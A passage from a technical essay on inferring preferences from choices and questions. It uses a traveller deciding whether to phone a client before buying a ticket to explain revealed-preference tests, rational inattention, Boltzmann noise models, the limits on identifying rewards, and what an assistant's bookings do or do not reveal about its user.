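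That argument assumes that the same information is equally hard to get in both problems. If the clients she visits on expensive trips are harder to reach, her accuracy could fall even when she is acting rationally.

### Why the observer gets a range

Caplin and Dean use the conditions to test whether an agent learns optimally and to infer its cost of learning. To infer preferences, an observer instead treats the payoffs as unknown and finds which values satisfy the same conditions.

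Each comparison yields an inequality, so the result is a set of possible values. Suppose the accuracies in the last example were reversed, so that the traveller is right 70 percent of the time on the trip with $5 at stake and 80 percent of the time on the trip with $20 at stake. Ten more points of accuracy would have been worth $0.50 to her on the $5 trip, where she didn't gather the extra information, and were worth $2 on the $20 trip, where she did. The extra information therefore costs her between $0.50 and $2, and the record doesn't narrow this range further.

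An observer who knows that the extra information costs $1 but doesn't know the stakes can use the same reasoning to conclude that the first trip had at most $10 at stake and the second at least $10. If the cost is also unknown, the scaling problem from the asking region returns, and the record bounds the stakes only as multiples of that cost.

More observations of the same two trips make the frequencies more precise but don't shrink the set. Observing the traveller on new trips can shrink it. For example, if she is more accurate on some trip than on an $8 trip but less accurate than on a $12 trip, that trip's stakes must be between $8 and $12.

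The observer also can't see everything the agent learned. A client might tell the traveller that the meeting is "probably off" or "definitely off". If she buys the refundable ticket after either reply, the observer can infer only the average of the two. In the appendix to their paper, Caplin and Dean prove that the agent's actual information is always at least as informative as what the observer reconstructs from acts. The test may therefore miss a profitable exchange of information, but it won't find one that didn't exist.

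### Agents that decide when to stop asking

The traveller might make several calls and stop when she is sure enough. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020) apply the two conditions to such agents in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a Bayesian stopping problem, the agent starts with a prior belief and receives noisy observations one at a time. After each one, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule, then either continues and incurs a penalty or stops and takes a final act. It also incurs a penalty if the final act is wrong.

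The observer in the general theorem knows the prior, the true state and how often each final act follows each state, but not what the agent observed, how reliable the observations were or how many there were.

The observer needs a record of the same agent in several environments where the source of information and the cost of each observation stay the same but the costs of the final acts differ. To show from one environment that the agent stopped at the right time, the observer would have to compare its strategy with infinitely many others, without knowing which strategies its source of information makes possible. With several environments, the observer can compare each strategy with those the agent used elsewhere, all of which were clearly available to it. At least two environments must differ in the costs of the final acts, because otherwise the agent behaves identically in all of them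 and there are no different strategies to compare.

Their proof replaces the agent's sequence of observations with one imaginary observation that leads directly to its final belief. For example, three calls that leave the traveller 90 percent sure are treated as a single call with the same result. This turns the stopping problem into the kind that Caplin and Dean had already solved.

Let sₘ(x,a) be the cost of stopping with act a in environment m when the state is x, and let Hₘ(n) be the lowest average stopping cost that the agent could reach in environment m with the information it gathered in environment n. The observer looks for costs that satisfy

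Σ pₘ(x | a) [sₘ(x,a) − sₘ(x,b)] ≤ 0

for every environment and every pair of acts, where pₘ(x | a) is how often the state was x when the agent chose a. They must also satisfy, for every cycle of k environments,

H₁(1) + H₂(2) + … + Hₖ(k) ≤ H₁(2) + H₂(3) + … + Hₖ(1)

These are the two earlier conditions written with costs instead of payoffs. They are convex in the unknown costs, so if two lists of costs satisfy the conditions, any average of them does too. Standard software can solve such problems quickly. Conventional IRL methods would have to solve the agent's stopping problem again for each candidate reward function, which is far slower when the agent's beliefs are part of the state.

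Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy prove that some costs pass if and only if the agent's behaviour is consistent with optimal stopping, and that an optimal agent's true costs always pass. Here "optimal" means only that the agent's strategy in each environment does at least as well there as the strategies it used in the others. A traveller who makes one pointless call before every trip could count as optimal, because all of her strategies include that call.

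An agent can also pass the test trivially. If all acts have the same payoff within each state, both inequalities hold whatever the agent did, because an agent that is indifferent between the acts can't choose wrongly. The observer has to rule out such payoffs before the general test can reject any agent. Caplin and Dean don't face this problem when they test for optimal learning, because they take the payoffs as known.

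Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy suggest several uses for the theorem, including analyzing medical diagnosis software that outsiders can run but not inspect. The theorem suits this use well because an outsider could give the software cases with known diagnoses and so would always know the true state.

### Testing hypotheses and searching

The first special case is sequential hypothesis testing, in which the agent must decide which of two hypotheses is true and incurs a fixed penalty for each observation. The best strategy is to keep observing while the probability of one hypothesis is between two thresholds, a range much like the asking region for a single call.

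The observer now also knows the average number of observations in each environment. It can set the cost of one observation to 1 and express the losses from mistakes in that unit. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy require every mistake to have a positive loss, which excludes the indifferent agent. They also assume that the observer knows something about where the thresholds lie relative to the ratio of the losses. This assumption ensures that an agent using a strategy from another environment would still want to follow that strategy's conclusion, and makes the inequalities linear.

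Suppose the traveller makes 2 calls on average before ordinary trips and is right 80 percent of the time, but makes 4 before important ones and is right 90 percent of the time. Let L be the loss, measured in calls, from either kind of mistake on an ordinary trip. Her expected loss on an ordinary trip, including the calls, is 0.2L + 2, and it would be 0.1L + 4 if she used the more careful strategy. Her choice implies that 0.2L + 2 ≤ 0.1L + 4, so L is at most 20 calls. On important trips the inequality is reversed, so the loss from a mistake is at least 20 calls.

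In the second case, search, the agent looks through several places until it finds an object. It makes no final choice that could be wrong, and the unknown preferences are the costs of looking in each place. For each location of the object, the observer knows how many times, on average, the agent looked in each place. The observer doesn't need to know the order of the searches or their total number.

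For example, suppose the traveller has mislaid her passport, which is in her desk with probability 0.2 and in a box in the loft with probability 0.8. She always finds it if she looks in the right place. If she starts with the desk, she searches the desk once and the loft 0.8 times on average. If she starts with the loft, she searches the loft once and the desk 0.2 times on average. One day she has a sprained ankle and starts with the desk. She accepts an average of 0.8 more desk searches to save 0.2 loft searches, so searching the loft must be at least four times as unpleasant as searching the desk. On another day she starts with the loft, so searching it must be at most four times as unpleasant. Her searches alone therefore bound a preference, even though she buys nothing at the end.

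Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy check both cases in simulations with three environments, using 100,000 trials for hypothesis testing and a million for search. The true costs fell inside the inferred sets, as the theorem predicts, but so did many other costs that fit the behaviour equally well.

To get a single estimate, they choose the costs that satisfy the inequalities by the widest total margin, less a penalty for large costs. They tried this on 100 simulated environments with ten million trials and reported an accuracy of "up to 95%". That figure comes from the lowest relative error they found, 0.042, when they varied the penalty's weight between 0 and 100. Finding the best weight required the true costs, which an observer of a real agent wouldn't know. The true costs were also drawn uniformly from between 4 and 10, so an observer who guessed 7 for every cost would have a relative error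 of about 0.24. The method clearly improves on that guess, but by less than "95%" suggests.

Real records are also much shorter. If the traveller was right 71 percent of the time at low stakes and 70 percent at high stakes, she fails the second condition, but with 100 trips of each kind, a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy therefore calculate how far the observed frequencies would have to move to change the verdict. Their bounds on the probability of rejecting an optimal agent or accepting a non-optimal one shrink as this distance and the length of the record increase. In the example with 100 environments, the general version of these bounds applies once the record contains about 1,000 trials per environment. The bound for hypothesis testing also requires the observer to know the longest time the agent might take. The bound for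 search requires each place to be equally likely to contain the object and equally easy to search successfully.

These tests resemble Afriat's theorem in consumer theory, which gives inequalities that have a solution exactly when some utility function explains a finite list of purchases and budgets. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that the condition on exchanging information is a special case in which information replaces goods and every inequality has the same multiplier. The constant multiplier means that a dollar counts equally in every problem. If the multiplier could vary, the traveller who was right 80 percent of the time for $5 and 70 percent of the time for $20 would pass, as long as a dollar on the $5 trip mattered to her at least four times as much as a dollar on the $20 trip.

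### Beliefs and rewards cannot both be free

The prior in all of these inequalities has to be the agent's own. Suppose again that half of the traveller's meetings fall through and that she buys the right ticket 80 percent of the time, but that she believes three quarters of them fall through. Using her belief in the calculation puts v/u between 1/12 and 4/3 instead of between 1/4 and 4. The record only limits the product of v/u and the odds she gives to cancellation, which must lie between 1/4 and 4, so the observer can double the odds and halve v/u and still fit the record equally well.

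In every problem of this kind, a change in the agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in payoffs, because expected value multiplies each payoff by its probability. Rawat and Rust explain the difficulty by counting unknowns. In the earlier example with 10 states and 3 actions, the reward function had 30 numbers. The agent's beliefs about where each action leads add 270 more, since each of the 30 combinations of state and action needs a distribution over 10 next states, which has 9 independent probabilities. The discount factor brings the total to 301, but behaviour still supplies only 20 independent probabilities.

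Rawat and Rust also describe a reward function that fits any Boltzmann agent perfectly. The observer sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. Every state then has the same value, so the agent has no reason to care what comes next, and the reward fits whatever the agent believes about the future. For a traveller who often phones her client, this reward function implies that she likes making phone calls and would keep phoning even if the client stopped answering.

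Economists usually solve this problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from data and use behaviour to learn the rewards. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It is least plausible for people in unfamiliar situations, who are also the most likely to ask questions.

Another solution is to find something that changes beliefs without changing payoffs, as Rambachan did with the records of defendants. Kristensen and Zhu (2026, *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*) note that earlier work on dynamic choice used restrictions of this type to recover both preferences and beliefs.

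### What stronger assumptions add

Kristensen and Zhu's own results concern agents that already know part of each option's payoff, such as its price, and can learn about the rest at a cost. They replace the unknown cost function of the earlier theorems with a cost proportional to Shannon information, which measures how much the agent's uncertainty falls. The resulting choice probabilities resemble those of the Boltzmann model.

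With this assumption and enough variation in recorded characteristics, the observer can determine exact values where the earlier theorems gave only ranges. The results are strongest if the observer knows that agents' beliefs are correct. If it doesn't know this, it can still identify how payoffs and information costs depend on the recorded characteristics. It can also identify the prior if agents don't differ in unrecorded ways. If they do, which is surely the usual case, the observer can identify the prior only by assuming that the prior is close to the true distribution.

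This is consistent with the trade between beliefs and payoffs, which works because an unrestricted cost of information can adjust to fit any prior. Shannon information depends on the prior in a fixed way, so changing the agent's prior changes how much it would give up to learn, and behaviour can reveal the difference. If the true cost has another form, the observer will still get precise estimates, but they may be wrong.

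Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, uses the same cost but a less detailed record. The observer sees only the share of people who choose an option, not what it was actually worth to each of them. Wang therefore needs one recorded characteristic that changes the known part of the payoff, such as a wage, and another that changes only the cost of information, such as the clarity of a job description. People's tastes must be independent of both characteristics, and people must know the distribution of tastes in advance, though not their own taste for the job in question.

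The share of workers who accept at each wage shows how their implied reservation wages are distributed. Wang uses the moments of that distribution, such as its mean and variance, to recover the payoff coefficients and the cost of information at each level of clarity. Wang then recovers the distribution of tastes. Kristensen and Zhu point out that their own argument, unlike Wang's, does not rely on cases in which the cost of information approaches zero, where people choose as if they were fully informed.

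Wang applies the method to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Estimated information costs were lowest, and close to zero, when the description explained both what the worker had to do and how much of it there was. At the original pay, the estimated average probability of taking a task is 2.62 percent, and it would be 12.87 percent with full information. An observer who assumed that workers already knew what the tasks involved would take the low figure as evidence that they dislike the work or want much more money. But according to the model, more of them would accept if it were easier to find out what the tasks involved.

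Those percentages are predictions from the model, and they depend on clear descriptions affecting only how hard it is to learn about a job. If workers also take a clear description as a sign of an honest employer, the description makes the job itself more attractive, and the method will attribute some of that attraction to the job being easier to learn about.

### When the state is what someone wants

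Every result that uses the true state assumes that the observer can learn that state independently of the agent's preferences. This is reasonable for questions about facts. For example, the airline can find out whether the meeting took place without knowing anything about the traveller's attitude to risk.

An assistant that asks users what they want is in a different position, because the state it is uncertain about is the user's preference. It might ask, for example, whether she would prefer the quiet hotel or the central one. To apply Caplin and Dean's conditions, an observer would need to know how often the assistant books the quiet hotel for people who prefer it. That requires knowing who those people are, which is what the observer is trying to infer.

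Without that knowledge, very different accounts fit the same bookings. Suppose an assistant books the quiet hotel for 60 of 100 users. Perhaps 60 wanted quiet and it booked correctly for everyone. Or perhaps 50 did, and it booked correctly for 80 percent of them and 60 percent of the others, which gives 40 correct quiet bookings and 20 mistaken ones.

If the observer treats each user's answer as the true state, the test measures only how well the assistant follows answers. The payoffs the observer recovers are also the assistant's, meaning how strongly it avoids a wrong booking, and they match the user's only if the assistant's developer succeeded in making them match. To learn what users want, the observer needs a model of how their answers depend on what they want, including how often they misunderstand the question or answer carelessly.

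## Noise models for asking and acting

People who ask before they act still make mistakes. They forget to phone to check that a meeting is on, phone when they don't need to, or hear that the meeting is off and buy a nonrefundable ticket anyway. An observer needs a model of these errors, and the choice of model can change the preferences it infers.

### Boltzmann choice with a question among the options

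The simplest approach is to apply the Boltzmann model to all three of the traveller's options: buying the nonrefundable ticket (act 1), buying the refundable one (act 2) and phoning the client first. Her expected losses are pL2, (1 − p)L1 and c, where p is her probability that the meeting falls through. She takes each option with a probability proportional to exp(−β × its expected loss). The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, are then

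ln[P(ask)/P(act 1)] = β(pL2 − c)

ln[P(ask)/P(act 2)] = β[(1 − p)L1 − c]

Each of these is linear in p. The line for act 1 has slope βL2 and equals −βc when p is zero. The line for act 2 has slope −βL1. An observer who knows p and sees enough decisions at two or more values of p can therefore work out βL1, βL2 and βc.

This example uses the earlier values of L1 = 5, L2 = 20 and c = 1, with β = 1. When p is 0.05, the traveller phones as often as she buys the nonrefundable ticket, so the log-odds of phoning are 0. When p is 0.1, she phones 2.7 times as often as she buys, so the log-odds are 1. The log-odds rise by 1 when p rises by 0.05, so the slope, βL2, is 20. Extending the line back to p = 0 gives log-odds of −1, so βc is 1. As before, knowing that the call costs her $10 sets the scale, so L2 is $200 and β is 0.1 per dollar.

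Noise in the traveller's choices can give the observer more information about her preferences. If a perfectly consistent traveller phones when p is 0.1, the observer learns only that L2 is at least 10 times c. If she is noisy, how often she phones also shows how much better phoning is than buying. But this extra precision depends on her choices following the exponential formula.

The formula also has two versions, which give different results when agents ask questions. Skalse and Abate distinguish an agent that values each option as if it will choose perfectly afterwards from one that also values variety in its later choices. The equations above describe the first kind. An agent that values variety gives phoning a bonus, because it still has a ticket to choose after the call. The bonus is ln(1 + exp(−βL))/β, where L is the loss from choosing the wrong ticket. At β = 1 this is less than 0.01.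 At β = 0.1 it is 4.7 if the meeting is on and 1.3 if it is off, which is more than the call costs. An observer who used the equation for act 1 would estimate c at −3.7 and conclude that the traveller enjoys phoning. With the equation for act 2, the observer would estimate c at −0.3, and could at least tell from the disagreement that the model was wrong.

### When the observer has the wrong beliefs

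The observer still has to know the traveller's beliefs. If she phones and buys the nonrefundable ticket equally often when she believes the chance of cancellation is 0.05, then L2/c is 20. An observer that assumes she believes the chance is 0.02 will conclude that L2/c is 50.

This error may not be visible in the fit. If the traveller's probabilities are always 2.5 times what the observer assumes, the line for act 1 is still perfectly straight but steeper, so she looks more anxious rather than noisier.

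The observer can detect the mistake from the line for act 2, which starts at β(L1 − c), or 4 in the example. The other line shows that βc is 1, so βL1 is 5 and the line for act 2 should fall by 5 for each unit of p. With the inflated beliefs, it falls by 12.5. The two lines supply four numbers and the model has only three unknowns, so an observer who suspects a constant exaggeration can estimate it.

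The observer can learn the ratio of the two losses without knowing what the traveller believes, as long as it can tell which trips she considered equally risky. Each group of equally risky trips gives one pair of log-odds, and when plotted, the pairs fall on a line with slope −L1/L2. But the observer can't learn how large the losses are compared with the cost of a call. A traveller with losses of 7.5 and 30 and a call that costs 3 would produce the same line as one with losses of 5 and 20 and a call that costs 1, if their beliefs differed in the right way.

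### Counting one question as ten

A question can be phrased in many ways, and the Boltzmann model's predictions depend on how many of them the observer lists as separate options. Suppose phoning to ask whether the meeting is on and the two purchases are equally attractive. The model predicts that the traveller phones one third of the time. But if the observer lists ten ways of asking as ten separate options, the model predicts that she asks 10/12 of the time, or 83 percent.

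This also distorts the inferred preferences. If she really asks a third of the time, an observer with ten questions on its list will overestimate the cost of asking by ln(10)/β, or 2.3/β, to account for her not asking more often. With β = 1, a true cost of 1 is inferred as 3.3, and L2/c falls from 20 to about 6. An assistant built on a language model might have a thousand ways to phrase a question, which would make the overestimate 6.9/β.

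In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) propose a remedy for a similar problem in robotics, where a robot predicts which path a person will take and many of the possible paths are nearly the same. They divide each option's exponential by its total similarity to all the options, including itself. Ten perfect paraphrases each have a total similarity of 10, so together they count as one option, and the predicted share of asking returns to one third. If two questions instead have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, each has a total of 1.5, so together they count as 1.33 options. When the traveller also has two equally good acts to choose from, the model predicts that they ask one of the two questions 40 percent of the time.

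Bobu and colleagues tested the idea by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 percent of those who chose a good route went left. Another 37 people saw the same two routes and two more on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 percent of them would go left, and the similarity model predicted 47.5 percent. The observed figure was 41 percent, which is significantly different from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the similarity prediction. With so few people, though, the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The study is also only indirect evidence about questions, because the participants were choosing routes.

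To use this method for questions, the observer must decide which questions are similar. Bobu and colleagues compare paths by the features that affect their reward, and the equivalent for questions is to compare what their answers would reveal. "Is the meeting still on?" and "Has the meeting been cancelled?" should then count as one option even though they share few words, while "Is the meeting in Paris?" and "Is the meeting in person?" should count as two despite their similar wording.

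### Choices that depend on habit and attention

Rational inattention gives a different account of noise. If information has a cost of λ per unit of Shannon information, an agent that learns optimally chooses act a in state x with probability

P(a | x) = P(a) exp(U(a,x)/λ) / Σ P(b) exp(U(b,x)/λ)

where P(a) is how often it chooses a overall and U(a,x) is the payoff. Matějka and McKay derived this formula in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). It is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, except that each option is also weighted by its overall popularity. An agent that expects an option to be best will lean towards it unless it learns something to the contrary.

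If the traveller buys nonrefundable tickets on 80 percent of her trips, this adds ln(0.8/0.2) to the log-odds that she buys one on any given trip. An observer who fits a plain Boltzmann model will mistake this increase for a preference and overstate the advantage of nonrefundable tickets by λ ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39λ.

For example, suppose 70 percent of her meetings go ahead, and the right ticket is worth 1.61λ more to her than the wrong one whether the meeting is on or off. Under the formula, she buys the nonrefundable ticket 95 percent of the time when the meeting is on and 44 percent when it is off, or 80 percent overall. A plain Boltzmann fit would put the difference in value between the tickets at 3.0λ when the meeting is on and 0.22λ when it is off. The observer would think she minds overpaying much more than losing a fare, when she minds both equally.

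An observer who knows the overall shares can correct for them by including ln P(a) in the model. It must calculate the shares from trips that looked alike to the traveller before she learned anything. If it mixes trips to reliable clients with trips to unreliable ones, the correction will be wrong for both.

Attention may also differ from one choice to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies choices between two options using a simplified model inspired by the same theory, in which

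log-odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better one option would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking whatever comes first. β and η can vary from one comparison to another.

Xing proves that the frequencies of people's choices cannot separate rewards, attention and default tendencies. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some default tendencies reproduce the frequencies exactly. Even if the observer assumes that there are no defaults, any rewards will fit if they are higher for the option chosen more often in each comparison. Suppose the traveller chooses the quiet hotel over the central one 60 percent of the time, so the log-odds are about 0.4. She might hardly care which hotel she gets (a difference in value of 0.4 with β = 1), or she might care a lot but rarely notice which one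 is quiet (a difference of 4 with β = 0.1). Seeing her choose between the same hotels another thousand times won't tell the observer which is true.

Low attention would be a problem even if the observer knew β. Xing gives a lower bound on how many choices an observer needs to tell which of two options a person prefers. To keep the chance of error at or below 5 percent, the observer needs at least 20 choices when β times the difference in value is 0.4, and at least about 2,000 when it is 0.04.

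Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, option A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People choose A over B 60 percent of the time and A over C 60 percent of the time, but they choose B over C 88 percent of the time because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, but a standard model that assigns one score to each option and ignores attention ranks B above A because B beats C so heavily.

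Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes deviated from any single set of scores by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The deviation was small, about 0.003 bits per vote, and could also arise from combining different people and prompts. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the deviation was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The single-score model is therefore a good approximation of these votes, but that doesn't show that the scores reflect what people would prefer after careful thought. A consistent bias, such as a preference for a familiar format, would also fit a single set of scores perfectly.

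Xing proposes separating attention from preference by collecting other data, such as response times and measures of how hard people thought, and by finding interventions that make people pay more attention. The evidence for response times comes from a task in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Each response time carried a little information about the size of the difference (0.035 bits), while each choice carried almost none. But response times may not follow the same pattern when people choose between hotels.

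A recorded question can serve the same purpose. If the traveller thinks two hotels are equally likely to be the quiet one and pays $10 to find out which it is, the quiet hotel must be worth at least $20 more to her, by the same reasoning as for the tickets. Low attention can't be mistaken for indifference here, because an indifferent person wouldn't have paid.

### Why one β is not enough

Before she phones, the traveller has to weigh probabilities against losses, but once she hears that the meeting is off, she only has to remember which ticket is refundable. She will probably make more mistakes before phoning, so β should be lower there. Her purchases with and without asking also differ because she chooses which trips to ask about. If she phones about confusing trips and not about simple ones, her unaided purchases come mostly from the simple trips. If the answers she receives are not recorded,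 the choices she bases on them look like noise, which also lowers the apparent β.

Suppose β is 0.2 when she relies on her own guess and 1 when she has an answer. At p = 0.5 her expected losses from the two tickets are 10 and 2.5, so the log-odds in favour of the refundable ticket are 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5. An observer who measured β from her informed purchases and applied it to this unaided choice would infer a difference in expected loss of 1.5 instead of 7.5, and would conclude that she cares a fifth as much as she does. A compromise value for both kinds of choice, such as 0.5, would understate the stakes in her unaided choices and overstate them in her informed ones.

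The observer can instead estimate two values of β, one for her decisions before any answer and one for those after. If it knows the cost of a call, it can estimate the first β and the losses from the earlier decisions. If the losses stay the same after an answer, it can then estimate the second β from her later mistakes, though she may make too few for a precise estimate.

There is good evidence that β varies between people. In the experiment with the bars, Xing found that the effect of the same difference on people's choices varied by a factor of six. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, list earlier work in which β depends on a person's expertise or on the type of feedback, such as a comparison or a demonstration. Their method gives every comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability that the person's choice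 reflects a cognitive bias, and the method reduces β when that probability is high. They tested this on questions with known correct answers, using simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They report that the trained models preferred biased answers less often.

This method is better understood as a way of weighting data than as a model of noise. Horter and colleagues let β depend on which option the person chose, so the probabilities of the two options need not add up to 1. If the better option is worth 1 more, and β is 0.9 when the person chooses it and 0.1 when they don't, the probabilities are 0.71 and 0.48. The method also requires someone to decide which choices are biased, which is easy for a probability puzzle but much harder when a traveller pays $80 extra for a refundable fare.

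### How wrong the model can be

Every noise model is wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to a departure from its assumptions if every reward function the observer might infer from the actual behaviour is close enough to the true one. The model must also be able to account for all the behaviour the departure could produce, and inferences made with it must be acceptable when it is correct. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which departures the standard models are robust to.

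| How behaviour departs from the Boltzmann model | What the observer still gets right |
|---|---|
| β has a different value, the same in every situation | The ranking of all courses of action |
| The noise has another form, but the best action is always the most common one | The best course of action |
| The best action is sometimes not the most common one | Possibly not even the best course of action |
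| The transition probabilities or the discount factor differ slightly from what the observer assumes | Possibly very little |

The guarantees in the table cover the environment where the observer saw the behaviour. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no departures from it, so even a crude noise model helps.

In the traveller's case, a β that differs before and after an answer belongs in the second row. She still chooses her best option most often, so the observer will know what she should do at each belief, but may be wrong about how much worse the alternatives are. The observer is guaranteed to identify her best option only if it lets the reward vary freely from one belief to another. If it fits only L1, L2 and c, there may be no values that match her behaviour, and the closest fit could put the edges of the asking region in the wrong place.

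The agents that value variety belong in the third row. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.03, such a traveller would phone on 48 percent of trips and buy the nonrefundable ticket on 31 percent, although buying at once is better.

An error about the traveller's beliefs belongs in the last row, because her beliefs are her estimate of where each action leads. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that, again in the worst case, even a tiny error in the transition probabilities can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more. In the example with wrong beliefs, L2/c was off by a factor of 2.5. That error is serious but limited, because the observer assumed that only three numbers were unknown.

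They also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can turn the inferred reward function into its opposite. The proof relies on agents who care so little about what happens that their choices are almost random. If the traveller buys each ticket about half the time, a few chance purchases can reverse her apparent preference. The result is less worrying when people have strong preferences.

All these theorems assume a finite number of states that the agent can see. Skalse and Abate leave agents with partial information to future work. The theorems apply to the traveller only if the observer rounds the traveller's beliefs to a finite list of states.

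### Preferences and irrationality

All of the noise models so far assume that people tend to choose what is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the observer can't check this assumption from behaviour alone.

We can divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could be one that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. So without assumptions about the planner, the observer can't rule out any reward function.

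Suppose the traveller phones her client and then buys the right ticket. She may want the right ticket and be good at getting it, she may want the wrong ticket and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would get it, or she may want nothing and phone out of habit. Watching her in more environments doesn't show which explanation is true, because each can be extended to cover whatever she does there.

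Choosing the simplest explanation of the traveller's behaviour can't distinguish her preferences from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They start with the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour. A short addition to its program computes the behaviour itself, and another defines a reward of 1 for doing exactly that and 0 for doing anything else. Together with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, this reward function fits perfectly and is almost as simple as the simplest explanation, but it gives no useful information about what she wants. Reversing the sign of the original reward and making the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest also takes only a short addition, and the resulting pair fits the same behaviour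 with the opposite preferences.

This argument assumes a programming language in which those additions are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the useless ones, because it must specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own response is that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The Boltzmann model makes one such assumption, that people are more likely to choose better options. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because human errors are often systematic.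 If the traveller forgets to phone on ten trips in a row at p = 0.2, a Boltzmann model with her true losses and β = 1 gives this a probability of less than one in ten billion. An observer using the model will conclude that she doesn't mind losing a fare, even though she may just have a bad memory.

Another response is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the model of behaviour and the reward function in separate steps and found this difficult in practice. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. This suggests that an observer with reasonable assumptions can make progress by improving them, though it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, since someone still had to decide which models were more accurate.

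Questions don't remove the need for such assumptions. A traveller who wanted the wrong ticket, but always chose the action that served her goals worst, would phone her client just as often as one who wanted the right ticket and planned well. But questions do make some assumptions easier to accept, because it is more plausible that someone who takes the trouble to ask will use the answer to get what she wants than that every purchase she makes is close to optimal.

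The observer could also ask her directly which ticket she prefers, but her answer is behaviour too, so interpreting it also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that something as trivial as the order of the questions can change how people report their own values.

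## Assistants that ask the person they act for

When an assistant buys the traveller's ticket (arrangement B), the purchase reflects what the assistant thinks she wants, which may be quite different from what she would show she wants by buying it herself.

In an example from Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and it picks one with an extremely long layover. She would have wanted to avoid that but didn't think to mention it. An observer who treats the booking as her own choice will conclude that she doesn't mind long layovers.

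### What the act adds to the conversation

Let θ stand for the principal's preferences, h for the recorded conversation and a for the assistant's act. Suppose the act depends only on the assistant's prior and the conversation, so that the assistant takes act a with some probability π(a | h) that is the same for every θ. An observer who has read the conversation and then sees the act should believe

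P(θ | h, a) = P(θ) P(h | θ) π(a | h) / Σ P(θ′) P(h | θ′) π(a | h) = P(θ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible preferences θ′. The factor π(a | h) appears in every term, so it cancels. Given the conversation, the act adds nothing about what the principal wants.

The proof doesn't require the assistant to be rational. It can be noisy, badly trained or biased towards expensive hotels, because all of that is part of π. The questions cancel in the same way, since each one depends only on the assistant's prior and what the principal has said so far. Her answers are the only part of the record that depends on θ.

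If the conversation is hidden, the act can still be informative about θ, but only because it depends on the conversation. The probability of an act a given θ is then Σ π(a | h) P(h | θ), summed over the conversations h that might have taken place. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the act carries at most as much information about θ as the conversation.

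The assistant's action often reveals less about the user's preference than her answer does. Suppose an assistant is 90 percent sure that a user wants the cheap option, and asks her. She answers "expensive", and such answers are right 80 percent of the time. The probability that she wants the cheap option falls to 69 percent, so if both mistakes are equally bad, the assistant books the cheap option, as it would have if she had answered "cheap". An observer who sees only the booking therefore learns nothing from it about what she wants. If the observer also reads the chat log, they learn that the chance she wants the expensive option has risen from 10 to 31 percent.

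### Counting the assistant's prior twice

Now suppose the prior probability that the user wants the cheap option is 0.7. An assistant that never asks will book the cheap option for her 100 times.

An observer using ordinary IRL treats the 100 bookings as choices by someone who knows what she wants. If it uses a Boltzmann model with β = 1 and assumes that the preferred option is worth 1 more than the other, each cheap booking multiplies the odds in favour of "cheap" by 2.7. After five bookings the observer puts the probability of "cheap" at 99.7 percent, and after 100 it is almost certain. But the assistant would have made the same 100 bookings for a user who wanted the expensive option, so the correct probability is still 70 percent.

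If the assistant asks once and she answers "expensive", the probability of "cheap" falls to

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

The assistant now books the expensive option, and 100 such bookings leave the probability at 0.37.

| Record | Probability of "cheap" if the observer treats the bookings as her choices | Correct probability of "cheap" |
|---|---|---|
| No question, 100 cheap bookings | Almost 1 | 0.70 |
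| She answers "expensive", no bookings yet | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| She answers "expensive", 100 expensive bookings | Almost 0 | 0.37 |

Among 1,000 users like this, 700 want the cheap option and 300 don't. If the assistant never asks, ordinary IRL infers a preference with certainty for every user and is wrong about 300. If the assistant asks each user once, it books the right option for 800, and ordinary IRL infers the wrong preference with certainty for 200.

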